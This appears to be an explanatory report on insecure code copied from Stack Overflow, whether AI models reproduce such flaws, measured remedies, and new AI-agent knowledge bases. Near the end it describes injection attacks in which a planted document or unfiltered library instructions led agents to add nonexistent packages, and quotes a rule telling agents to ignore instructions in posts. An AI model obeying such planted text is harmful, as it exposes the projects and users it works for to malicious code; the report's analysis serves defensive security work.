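A model may also give a safer answer than an old post with a high score. Even GPT-3.5 identified ECB mode and the obsolete DES method as insecure in almost every case once Firouzi and Ghafari asked for secure code. A reader can ask a model to explain a line or adapt it to a different setting, but an old answer changes only if a volunteer edits it, and volunteers rarely fix insecure encryption code. A company can replace a model for all its users in a day, though the new one may bring new mistakes.

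Current models probably give safer answers than many old posts, particularly to short, self-contained questions, where they score highest. But nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Hamer and colleagues using a 2026 model, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### Whether forums are the cause

A model's code having the same flaw as a forum post is weak evidence that the model learned it from the forum. The mistake may simply be easy to make, which could also explain the chatbots that wrote vulnerable file servers. Fixed keys and missing checks are just as common in tutorials, projects and beginners' own work.

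Some flaws in recent models are unlikely to come from old forum answers. In one task, Santos de Moura and colleagues asked models to write a program that searches a text for whatever the user types. Earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote a plain text search, which was safe. The newest flagship models wrote code that treats the user's input as a regular expression, a pattern written in a special notation, so an attacker can submit one that keeps the program busy for a very long time. If old forum posts were the cause, the earlier models would probably have made the same mistake, since they had probably learned from many of the same posts.

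There is better evidence that models can reproduce flawed public code from training. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues read 20 failed attempts by each of the six agents. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rewrote the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so even more literally. The agents had no network access, and the researchers had removed the original code and its history. But the code came from open-source projects, and asking a model to rebuild part of a known project encourages it to recall the original. The result also doesn't show how often forum answers are the source of the flaws that models reproduce.

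Removing the flawed text from training would be a more direct test. Researchers could choose a hundred insecure forum answers and train two otherwise identical models, the first with those answers in its training text and the second without. They would then ask both models related questions and attack the resulting programs. They would also have to remove copies of the answers from projects and tutorials, or the second model could still learn the flaws there. Deleting so much text might leave that model knowing less about the subject, so replacing each flawed snippet with a corrected one would be a fairer comparison. If the second model wrote the flaws much less often, the public examples would be a cause. To separate the effect of the forum posts from that of the copies, the researchers would need a third model, trained without the posts but with the copies.

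Nobody appears to have published this experiment for forum code. Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, and a small model might depend more on common examples than a large one does. A cheaper approach is to look for distinctive details, such as the fixed seed "this is a key" in some of Stack Overflow's random number code. If a model produces that phrase when the question doesn't contain it, the model probably learned it from that code or a copy, although this wouldn't identify the particular post.

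Testing the effect of looking up a page is much easier, because it needs no training. Researchers could ask the same model the same question with a flawed forum answer, the corrected answer, the flawed answer and its warning comment, or no page. Any consistent difference in the security of the code would come from the page.

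## Which interventions reduced the spread

A remedy can act on the forum, while a programmer is copying code, or after the flawed code is in an app. It can also prevent the problem earlier by making the secure option the default. Researchers have tested some remedies in short experiments, and companies have introduced others to millions of users without a comparison group. Few remedies have been both tested in experiments and widely introduced, so a warning that worked in a laboratory may never have protected a real app.

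### Comments, edits and the order of answers

A warning comment takes almost no effort to write, but it often fails to stop people copying the code. Jallow and Bugiel found that a growing share of Stack Overflow comments discuss security, and they cite research showing that comments can prompt edits. Yet Jallow and colleagues found programmers copying flawed code that already had a warning below it.

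Proposing a correction seems to work better. Forum users adopted most of the fixes that Zhang and colleagues suggested, though researchers probably explain their suggestions better than most readers do. An edit also helps visitors who never read the comments. We don't know how many new copies of the flaw a typical correction prevents.

In 2021 Stack Overflow began a project on outdated answers and stopped pinning the accepted answer at the top. It later added a Trending sort option, which gives recent votes more weight. These changes could help with threads like the 2011 one whose accepted answer used the obsolete DES method, because a newer, secure answer is now more likely to appear first. But both still rely on votes, and a typical insecure answer scores about as well as a typical secure one. Readers may stop voting for advice that no longer works, but they have little reason to abandon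 insecure code that still works. No published study seems to have measured whether either change made the code people copy more secure.

### A version of Stack Overflow with security warnings

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!*, carried out the most direct test of warnings at the moment of copying. They built a version of Stack Overflow with nudges, which change how a page presents choices but don't forbid any of them. A program trained on labelled examples judged each encryption or certificate snippet, and the site then did four things:

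- It put a warning on insecure snippets and marked the line at fault.
- Below the warning, it listed posts with similar code that had no known problem.
- It put snippets without known problems in a green box with a check mark.
- When someone copied an insecure snippet, it blurred the rest of the page.

The design also moved posts with only secure code to the top of the search results, but the paper doesn't list this among the features that participants had. The study's results are therefore not evidence that reordering works.

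The experiment had 27 participants, mostly students. The researchers randomly assigned 16 to the site with nudges and 11 to the ordinary one. Everyone had an hour for five Java tasks and could consult only a restricted set of Stack Overflow posts. The instructions didn't mention security or explain the warnings.

| Task | Secure solutions with nudges | Secure solutions without |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an encryption method and mode | 87% | 82% |
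| Create a secret key | 85% | 40% |
| Create a random starting value for encryption | 46% | Lower, but not significantly |
| Choose a version of TLS | 38% | Lower, but not significantly |
| Accept only one server's certificate | 77% | 33% |

After the researchers adjusted for the task and the participants' experience, the odds of a secure solution were about 3.7 times as high with the nudges. The nudges had no detectable effect on whether the code worked.

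The groups were small, however. The percentages fit counts of 11 secure solutions out of 13 versus 4 out of 10 for the secret key, and 10 out of 13 versus 3 out of 9 for the certificate. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both differences, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.03 and 0.04. The benefit is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported.

Participants copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones with or without the warnings, but those who had the warnings tended to discard the insecure copies, while the others pasted them into their programs. Fischer and colleagues credit the blurred page for this difference, which is plausible, although they didn't test each feature separately. Participants rarely used the list of alternatives, clicking its links only 22 times and pasting code from the linked posts four times.

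All the insecure solutions to the TLS task came from snippets with a clear warning on them. In the task with the random starting value, four insecure solutions used code that the program had wrongly marked as safe. Checking snippets one at a time also can't prevent people from combining safe snippets in an insecure way. Other participants did this by using an empty array from one safe snippet as the starting value in another.

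For 99.4% of the insecure methods on the forum, the program found a secure alternative to recommend that served the same purpose. These purposes were broad categories, such as setting up encryption, so the alternative might not fit the reader's code. The researchers also point out that an attacker could write malicious code that the program mistakes for secure, and the green check mark would then help spread it. Stack Overflow doesn't appear to have adopted the design, so we don't know whether people would still notice the warnings after seeing them every day.

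### Warnings in the browser, the editor and the library

Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that adds warnings to Stack Overflow without the forum's cooperation. It looks up each post in a database of vulnerable snippets and, if it finds a match, explains the flaw and suggests safer code from other posts. The researchers offered it as a proof of concept and didn't test whether it changed what people copied. It can warn only people who have installed it, and only about snippets that someone has already reviewed. Of the 15 maintainers who answered the researchers' survey, 14 thought automatic detection would be useful, but only seven chose a browser extension as a way to receive warnings, the same number as chose automatic emails.

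FixDroid checks encryption code and offers quick fixes inside Android Studio, the program in which many developers write Android apps. Nguyen, Wermke and colleagues reported in *A Stitch in Time* (2017) that developers with no security background wrote code with significantly fewer security problems when they used FixDroid. The tool can catch a flaw whether the code came from a forum, a colleague or the developer's own memory.

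A programming library can also give the warning itself. Gorski and colleagues tested this in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), an online experiment with 53 participants. When someone used an encryption library insecurely, the library explained the problem and, where possible, suggested replacement code. Of the participants who received this advice, 73% fixed their insecure code. Developers don't have to install anything extra, but the library's maintainers have to add the warnings and keep them up to date.

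### Google Play's deadlines

Google can require developers to fix flaws because it controls which Android apps and updates appear in Google Play. Its App Security Improvement programme scans apps for known flaws and alerts developers by email and in the Play Console, the website where they manage their apps. The flaws include inadequate certificate checks, according to Android Authority. Alerts typically come with a timeline, and for some flaws Google may refuse further updates until the developer fixes the problem. Cyware counts about 24 warning campaigns with a deadline and seven without one.

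Google's totals are far larger than those for any other remedy in this section. *Google's ASI program has helped secure 275,000 apps* (Technology Decisions) reports that 90,000 developers had improved 275,000 apps with the programme's help by the start of 2017. VentureBeat (2019) reports that the totals had passed 1 million apps and 300,000 developers by February 2019, although only about 75,000 apps were added in 2018. If Google counted the same way throughout, about 650,000 apps were fixed in 2017. A campaign against a flaw in one popular library might explain the jump, since every app that included the library would count separately.

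These figures cover apps that the public could install, which makes them more relevant than laboratory results. But they come from Google itself and cover every type of flaw in the programme. They also have no comparison group, so they include fixes that some developers would have made anyway.

The count of repairs may also be too high. Developers confirm a repair by uploading a new version and checking whether the scanner that found the flaw still reports it. Test submissions by Oltrogge and colleagues suggest that this scanner is easy to pass, so a developer could probably clear an alert by replacing an empty certificate check with a longer one that is just as unsafe.

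Oltrogge and colleagues also found that vulnerable certificate code was still common four years after the blocking policy began, though the policy may well have removed many of the simplest cases of disabled checks. Blocking updates puts little pressure on developers who have stopped updating their apps.

### Voluntary reports and automatic alerts

Researchers who report flaws to open-source projects can't impose a deadline, and repair rates have varied widely. The rate was only about 1% for Verdi and colleagues, although each of their reports described the flaw, gave an example attack and explained how to fix it. It was 14% for the file server campaign and 77% for the outdated copies that Jallow and colleagues reported. Those copies were in popular projects, and the correct code was already on the forum, which probably made repairs easier.

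We can't say exactly how many repairs the reports caused without a group of similar projects that received no report. But the effect is more credible here than in Google's totals, because many of these flaws had gone unnoticed for years and some maintainers accepted the fixes researchers sent them.

GitHub has automated part of this process. It began showing projects security alerts in 2017, and later added automatic security updates and code scanning. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (2023) tracked security-related changes over the full history of more than 50,000 projects to estimate each feature's effect. All three improved security, but by very different amounts. The study is better evidence of cause and effect than a company's count of repaired apps. However, the alerts and updates cover only libraries, so only code scanning is likely to find a pasted snippet.

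### Safer defaults and corrected examples

A safer default can protect a program even if its developer knows nothing about the danger. Since Android 7, developers have been able to specify which certificates an app trusts in a settings file, without writing their own certificate check. Oltrogge and colleagues examined 1.3 million apps and found custom versions of this file in 99,212 of them, or about 7%. In 89% of those apps, the custom settings were less secure than the default, for example because they allowed unencrypted traffic.

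Most developers left the settings alone, and those who changed them usually made things worse. That is a good argument for making the default secure, but it doesn't show how many flaws the new system prevented, because an app without a custom file can still switch off the certificate check in its code.

The settings file also shows a weakness of tools that recommend forum code. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the file is the better way to handle certificates, but their program could suggest only Java snippets.

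When Naiakshina and colleagues studied password storage, even the frameworks with good tools for it still required programmers to choose them. The researchers suggested that secure storage should be automatic unless a programmer switches it off.

Simplified libraries can also help if they cover enough of what developers need. In an earlier experiment that Fischer and colleagues describe, simpler encryption libraries made code more secure, but participants completed fewer tasks with them. Participants often needed something the libraries didn't support, so they searched Stack Overflow again.

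A change to the platform can protect apps that already contain old code, as Android 10 did when it began rejecting certificates signed with SHA-1. But some bad defaults are hard to remove. If Java stopped using ECB when a program asked for plain "AES", existing programs might be unable to read data they had already encrypted.

Correcting an official example is easier than changing a platform, but it protects only people who read the corrected page. Readers of the unofficial MDN copy, for example, still get the unsafe file server. No one has measured whether programmers wrote the flaw less often after MDN corrected its own page.

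### Warnings and reminders for people who use AI

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, tested whether similar warnings work with an AI assistant. They gave 76 freelancers a password storage task. Three of the four groups used a manipulated assistant, similar to ChatGPT, that suggested MD5, an obsolete method so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of passwords. The researchers tried security reminders, warnings about the insecure suggestion, and official guidelines. These made participants more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about the suggestion still accepted weak code, often with confidence. Some of the other 68% would probably have rejected MD5 without the warning.

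In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues found that directly asking developers for security had a clearer effect. They randomly divided 80 freelancers into four groups and scored their password storage from 0 to 7. If a freelancer submitted a program that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked for a secure version.

| Instruction at the start | Average score at first | Average score at the end |
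|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store passwords securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Use an AI tool and store passwords securely | 3.3 | 3.9 |

A single sentence about security made a large difference whether or not the instructions also told people to use AI. Asking for security after the program was finished also helped, and 35 of the 41 people who were asked then submitted a new version. The other six had used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and most of them believed it protected the passwords.

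This remedy takes little effort and is consistent with earlier experiments. But the researchers knew which part of the program was likely to be insecure and asked about it. A client who doesn't know that passwords need special protection can't make the same request.

### Giving a model the forum's warnings

*SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) gives an AI model the comments that people tend to skip. It uses a collection of Stack Overflow answers with comments that mention security. After the model writes code, the system searches this collection for similar code and provides the matching answers and comments. The model then reviews its code and can revise it. Searching at this stage makes sense because the original request usually doesn't mention the vulnerability.

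The researchers compared this with asking the same model, GPT-4o mini, to review the code without forum discussion. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Programs | Flaws fixed with forum discussions | Flaws fixed without |
|---|---|---|
| Python, SALLM benchmark | 38 of 53 (72%) | 26 of 53 (49%) |
| Python, LLMSecEval benchmark | 21 of 23 (91%) | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Python, from real chatbot conversations | 232 of 240 (97%) | 90 of 240 (38%) |
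| C, LLMSecEval benchmark | 11 of 15 (73%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The forum discussions also helped more than telling the model which type of weakness to look for. The largest difference in the table is a little misleading because 188 of the 240 flaws from real conversations were of one type, and many of those programs only had a debugging setting switched on. Without that type, there is still a clear advantage, 44 of 52 against 22 of 52.

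It is less clear that the advantage came from the forum's security advice. In one debugging case, the comment the system found praised the debugger as "extremely useful", but the model switched it off anyway. In another case, the model fixed an XML-handling flaw that no comment mentioned. Perhaps any related discussion makes the model check the code more carefully. Giving the model forum discussions with the security comments removed could test this.

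The researchers relied on CodeQL to decide whether each flaw had gone, and it can be too lenient. In the paper's opening example, a web server runs whatever command a visitor sends. The central lines of the revised version are:

```python
command_list = shlex.split(command)
subprocess.call(command_list)
```

This stops a visitor from adding a second command after a semicolon, and CodeQL no longer reports a problem. But the visitor still chooses the first command, so a request containing `rm -r data` could delete a folder. A later example in the paper fixes this by allowing only commands from an approved list.

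The model is also old, and the researchers do not report testing whether the revised programs still worked. The experiment is good evidence that forum discussions can make a model's review more effective, but not that the resulting programs are safe.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Finding flaws in existing software helps only if someone fixes them, and AI models now find far more than maintainers are fixing. Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives companies and open-source groups access to its models so they can search important software for vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the project's results by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

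By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them publicly, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn findings. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these 5,276 (4%) and received reports of another 4,866. Anthropic had not yet reported the remaining 193. Since September, the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

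The list probably understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that some of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures and notes that the list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. Some open-source fixes may also appear without a public notice.

Even so, there are too few people to check each finding before it can be fixed. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic's staff had manually reviewed only about 6,000. When reports are unreliable, maintainers have to do this checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download program curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and six were confirmed as minor ones.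 eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

AI can also write many of the patches, but it does better on some than others. GPT-4 could patch most of the vulnerable file servers because the repair took about five lines and a test attack showed whether it had worked. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet gave two much newer models six complex vulnerabilities, and the models rarely produced a complete fix without side effects. Their patches often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could use. Most forum snippets are closer in size to the file server, so AI patches may work better for them, but a maintainer still has to review and accept each one.

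### Ranking the remedies

For changes to real software, the evidence ranks as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. GitHub's alerts, automatic updates and code scanning. Independent researchers estimated their effects across thousands of projects, although much of the benefit may concern libraries rather than copied snippets.
2. Reports to maintainers that include a fix. Accepted fixes are direct evidence, but the numbers are small and the success rate varies widely.
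3. Google Play's deadlines. They probably led to many more repairs than researchers' reports did, but the totals are Google's own and the scanner misses many flaws.
4. Safer defaults and corrected official examples. They can reach many people, but nobody has measured how many flaws they prevented.
5. Forum edits, the new sorting and the browser extension. None has a measured effect on released software.

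The order is different for experiments:

1. Explicitly asking developers for security, which helped in several experiments, with and without AI.
2. Warnings in a library or code editor, which led many participants to correct their code.
3. Nudges on the forum, which worked for some tasks in one small experiment.
4. Giving a model forum discussions, which worked well by the standards of a scanner but had no human participants.
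5. Warnings about an AI assistant's suggestions, which about a third of the people who received them didn't follow.

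## AI-written answers in shared knowledge bases

In December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. The answers took seconds to produce and looked convincing, but too many were wrong, and the volunteers who checked posts couldn't keep up. Less than four years later, the company opened a service on which AI agents write posts for other agents to use. Two similar projects had started a few months earlier. All three are too new for the kind of research described so far, but Stack Overflow's history suggests what to look for.

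### From a ban on AI answers to a forum with few questions

The ban was hard to enforce. In May 2023, Stack Overflow privately told moderators to stop flagging AI-generated content, and they went on strike the following month (huizhou92, *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*). The strike ended in August, and the ban stayed in place. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* (goncalovelosa, 2026) reports that the company's terms of service still barred AI agents from its platform when it launched a service for them in June 2026.

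Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) tested the moderators' complaint in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* They gave ChatGPT 517 questions from the forum and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. Twelve programmers who compared some of its answers with human ones preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The model is long out of date, so the 52% figure does not describe current models. The study graded general correctness and did not test whether the code could be attacked.

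Most programmers have since stopped asking questions on the forum. The number of new questions fell by more than 99%, from about 207,000 in March 2014 to fewer than 1,500 in July 2026. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) gives a much-quoted July count of 1,304, taken from the forum's public database. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) took its higher count from the same database about a week earlier, and huizhou92 got 1,346 from another of the company's public interfaces. Both the database and the interface exclude deleted questions, so a recent month's total can shrink as users and moderators remove posts. Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 questions for September. The published counts for some other months differ by more than deletions can explain, but not by enough to change the trend.

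The drop in questions has causes other than AI. The number had been falling since 2018, and many newcomers found the moderation hostile. But the forum still received 1.3 million questions in 2022, compared with only about 109,000 in 2025.

The company replied to reports of its death on October 29, 2026. In the passages Slashdot reprinted, the company's head of community argues that people now reach the forum's knowledge in other ways, such as through AI models trained on it. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking harder questions and using the site to check AI answers. The survey had 30,903 responses, probably from people more attached to the site than most programmers are.

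The reply is right that a count of new questions doesn't measure how much people read the archive. PPC Land puts the archive at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, all still available to people and models. But someone has to correct the flawed answers. Huxiu describes a working paper by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that users with high reputations had been leaving faster since 2022. If experts keep leaving, flaws in the existing answers will probably last even longer than they used to.

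When a chatbot gives insecure advice in a private conversation, other people can't see it and object. A shared knowledge base makes such advice visible to others again, or at least to other agents.

### How Stack Overflow for Agents works

Suppose an agent is connecting an online shop to a payment company and gets an error that nothing in its training explains. In its launch post for Stack Overflow for Agents, Stack Overflow describes roughly this sequence:

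1. The agent searches the service before trying to solve the problem itself. If it finds a suitable post, it uses that.
2. If it finds nothing and works out a solution, it drafts a post. Most such fixes would be a "TIL" (today I learned), which records what was broken, what the agent tried and what worked. A "Blueprint" describes a reusable design, and a "Question" describes a problem that is still unsolved.
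3. The agent shows the draft to the person it works for, who decides whether to publish it.
4. Other agents try the published solution and report what happened. goncalovelosa lists the three possible results: it worked as written, it worked with changes, or it did not work.
5. Agents can also vote on the post or reply to it. The reports, votes and replies accumulate around the original.

Human approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* reports that publication requires it, but the launch post describes it as an instruction in the agent's skill file, which explains how to use the service. If nothing else enforces the rule, an agent that fails to follow the instruction could publish without approval. The person approving the draft has also just seen the fix work and may not notice a security flaw, since even professional developers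 often fail to recognise that their code is insecure.

The service combines the later signals into a trust score. According to goncalovelosa, reports from agents that tried a solution count for more than votes. Under the skill file reproduced in Stack Overflow's *Stackoverflow for Agents Sofa*, agents should prefer the relevant post with the highest trust score, but not treat the score as a guarantee. Agents also have reputations, which they can't raise through their own activity, and each agent belongs to a person with a Stack Overflow account. These rules make cheating harder and give the agent's owner a reason to care about bad posts.

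The same file warns agents that posts are untrusted. It tells them to read and understand any code before running it, and to ignore instructions in a post to reveal secrets or change their behaviour. This is sensible advice, but an agent can understand code and still miss a flaw in it.

### Mozilla.ai's cq and Andrew Ng's Context Hub

Mozilla.ai introduced *cq* in March 2026. It lets agents query a store of short lessons, called knowledge units, before starting unfamiliar work. *cq* (2026) gives the example of the payment company Stripe, which signals success even when it refuses a request for coming too soon after others, and puts the error in the body of its reply. An agent that retrieves this lesson can write the right check the first time. Agents also propose new lessons, confirm those that prove correct and flag outdated ones.

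A hosted version followed, with private stores and a public one called the Global Commons. According to *cq exchange*, every agent could read the commons at launch, but only Mozilla.ai could add to it while the company worked out how to review other people's contributions. That restriction limits what the commons can contain, but it also prevents most of the problems discussed below.

Context Hub, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng and collaborators, began as a collection of documentation. Models often call outside services in ways that were correct when the models were trained but are now outdated. In *Context for Coding Agents*, Ng gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 choosing an older OpenAI interface even though its replacement had been available for a year. An agent can instead fetch the current instructions from Context Hub. *Let’s Help Agents Share Their Work* reports that the collection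 grew from under 100 documents to almost 1,000 in about a week.

| | Stack Overflow for Agents | *cq* | Context Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main content | Fixes, designs and unsolved problems | Short practical lessons | Documentation |
| Who can add to the public store | Agents with a registered owner | At launch, only Mozilla.ai | Anyone, if a maintainer accepts the document |
| What agents can add later | Votes, replies and reports of results | Confirmations and flags for outdated lessons | Votes, which go to the maintainers |

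Agents can also attach notes to a Context Hub document, but ecosyste.ms' *Context Hub* describes these as local, so other people's agents don't see them. Context Hub therefore depends more on its maintainers and less on a crowd than the other two do.

In September 2026, Stack Overflow updated Stack Internal, its private knowledge base for companies. According to 商傳媒's *Stack Overflow強化平台 助AI代理判讀企業知識可信度* (2026), the product scores each item by factors such as source, age and human confirmation, flags contradictions, and contacts an expert when an AI agent needs one. It can also import chat threads, but an analyst quoted in the article warns that these may contain guesses and mistakes.

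### What has happened since launch

There is little evidence of how much these services are used. EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reports that agent registrations rose to as much as ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin, but doesn't give the number of agents. The notes for PHP Architect's December 2026 podcast *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* mention that agents use TILs and Blueprints more than questions. Context Hub had 13,555 stars on GitHub, which shows interest rather than use. None of the three services seems to have published how often its entries are wrong or insecure.

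Some evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Mickey Shmueli, who tested what would happen if an attacker got a false document into Context Hub. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes how the document led agents to add nonexistent packages to a project's files. An attacker could later publish malicious code under one of those names. According to daily.dev's summary of the results for three Anthropic models, the smallest, Haiku, added the packages every time, Sonnet did so 53% of the time, and only the largest, Opus, reliably avoided doing so. Shmueli created LAP, a rival service, so had a reason to look for faults, but the test is easy to understand and others could repeat it.

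Researchers found a similar weakness in Context7, another documentation service. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that people who registered a library could add custom instructions for agents, which the service passed on unfiltered. Researchers demonstrated both attacks, but neither account describes a real victim.

Better models may resist planted instructions, as Opus already did. Honest mistakes are harder to recognise because nothing about them looks hostile. The forum studies are mostly about honest mistakes, and they support four predictions about how agents will handle them.

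### Reports that a fix works will say little about security

Votes and trust scores will probably reflect whether code works much more than whether it is secure. On the forum, neither scores nor acceptance marks reliably separated secure answers from insecure ones.

Reports from agents are more informative than votes, since an agent should have tried the solution before reporting. But a truthful report can still promote an insecure solution. For example, an agent's connection might fail because a test server signed its own certificate. The agent finds a post with the snippet that accepts every certificate, applies it, and the error disappears. It then reports "Worked as written," which raises the post's trust score and makes the next agent more likely to choose it. None of the three possible results records whether the program would reject an attacker's certificate.

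Agents may still do better than forum voters here. A current model will often recognise an empty certificate check, and if it has to add security to a solution, it can report that the solution needed changes. The prediction is more likely to hold for flaws that are hard to see or that matter only in certain settings.

Researchers could test the prediction by taking 200 secure and 200 insecure entries, all of which work, and comparing each secure entry's trust score with that of every insecure entry. If trust were unrelated to security, the secure entry would score higher in about half the comparisons, excluding ties, and chance would rarely move that share outside the range of 44% to 56%. A share of 70% or more would refute the prediction. The researchers would have to establish security by attacking the code, since a scanner might miss the same flaws the agents miss.

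### Why twenty confirmations may count as two

If twenty agents tend to make the same mistakes, their twenty favourable reports are weaker evidence than they look, because the later reports add little to the first few.

Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents. It is 0 if one agent's mistake tells us nothing about whether another will make it, and 1 if they always fail together. Suppose we average *n* reports, and the errors in each have variance *v*. When errors are independent, the average has variance *v*/*n*. Otherwise each pair of reports adds something extra, and the variance becomes:

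*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

To find out how many independent reports would be equally precise, we set this equal to *v*/*m* and solve for *m*:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 20 reports and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent reports is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation | 5 reports | 20 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 1,000.0 |
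| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many reports arrive, the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 20 reports to 1,000 gains almost nothing.

Two agents' failures can have a correlation of 0.5 without the agents being near copies of each other. Suppose each agent misses a certain kind of flaw 60% of the time. If they failed independently, both would miss it 36% of the time. If both miss it 48% of the time instead, the correlation is (0.48 − 0.36) / (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.5.

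Different models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion, and also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

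We can't put the 60% into the formula because it describes which wrong answer two models give once both have failed, not how often they fail together, which is *r*. The studies also used ordinary test questions and older models. Their results make a correlation near zero hard to believe, but we can't tell from them whether the right value for security checks is 0.2 or 0.7.

Reports from the same model are probably more alike than reports from different models. When Akhoundali and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for a file server, every attempt was vulnerable, so repeating the request gave them little new information. A few products also dominate. In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 55% of agent users in an April survey used Claude Code, and in 2025, 82% had used ChatGPT. Stack Overflow for Agents discounts activity among one person's agents, but twenty people could each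 have the same model check a post. The reports may also influence each other, if an agent that sees a high trust score checks less carefully for faults.

The formula can overestimate the effective number of reports because it assumes that each one provides at least some evidence on the question being asked. If all twenty agents checked only that the program connects, none of them tested its security, and the effective number of reports on security is zero. Attacking the program once with a forged certificate would provide more evidence about its security than many further reports that it connects.

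### Corrections will not reach most earlier copies

When someone corrects an entry, agents that search afterwards will get the new version. Code that agents have already written from the old version will mostly stay unchanged, as Jallow and colleagues found with copied forum snippets.

Agents could speed up corrections considerably compared with the forum, but they could also copy flawed answers much faster. At 100 copies a month, the forum's average delay allowed about 5,550 copies. If agents copied an entry 100 times a day, they would reach that number in 56 days, so a correction would have to come by then to avoid leaving more bad copies than the forum did.

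Stack Overflow presents the service as a source of data for AI companies to train and test their models on, so copies of some entries might end up in models, where nobody can edit them. If a company trains a model on an entry in March and somebody corrects the entry in April, the model may repeat the old version until a newer model replaces it.

The agents have to log in and start a session before they can search, so the operator could keep a list of which agents retrieved which entry. Nobody had such a list for snippets pasted from forums. After correcting an entry, the operator could notify the owner of every agent that had retrieved the old version.

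The prediction would be wrong if most copies changed soon after the original did. Researchers could follow 100 entries that had received a security correction, find projects that had used the earlier version, and check them again after 90 days. They would need to exclude projects they had contacted, because a researcher's report can prompt a fix. If more than half of the remaining projects had the correction, these services would have solved the forum's longstanding problem of corrections not reaching copies.

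### A few popular entries will cause most of the harm

Flawed code was common on the forum, but only a little of it spread widely. One certificate snippet accounted for most of the insecure matches in Android apps, though many of those apps may not have copied it. Hong and colleagues found only 27 insecure snippets in popular C and C++ projects.

Ranking by trust could increase the concentration. If one of two equally good posts gets two early confirmations, agents will try it more often and so confirm it more often. Stack Overflow acknowledges that a single bad Blueprint could mislead every agent building that type of system.

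The harm could instead be spread across many obscure entries that hardly anyone checks. People visited the forum with the same few thousand common problems, and a capable model can now solve most of those without searching. Agents may therefore use a shared knowledge base mainly for odd, recent problems, each of which affects few projects.

An analyst could settle this with the service's own records by identifying a sample of insecure entries, counting how often agents had used each one, and calculating what share of all uses went to the most used 1%. A share below about 10% would count strongly against the prediction. If the share were above 50%, a few experts could prevent most of the damage on a small budget by reviewing the most used entries.

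### Warnings outside the code will get lost

Some programmers copied flawed code from forum pages that already had a warning about it. They didn't copy the warning, so the next person to read or copy the project's code never saw it.

Stack Overflow for Agents keeps this separation. Its skill file tells agents to post corrections and caveats as replies. An agent that fetches a post can read all the replies, and won't overlook them just because they appear in small type at the bottom of the screen. But afterward, the project contains the code and probably not the reply. If another agent later uses that code as a pattern for a new feature, it may repeat the flaw, as the agents tested by Sun and colleagues did with insecure code already in a project.

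Replies can also mislead. A faulty test described on GitHub seemed to rule out the file server as the cause. An agent could repeat that test and post the result just as confidently.

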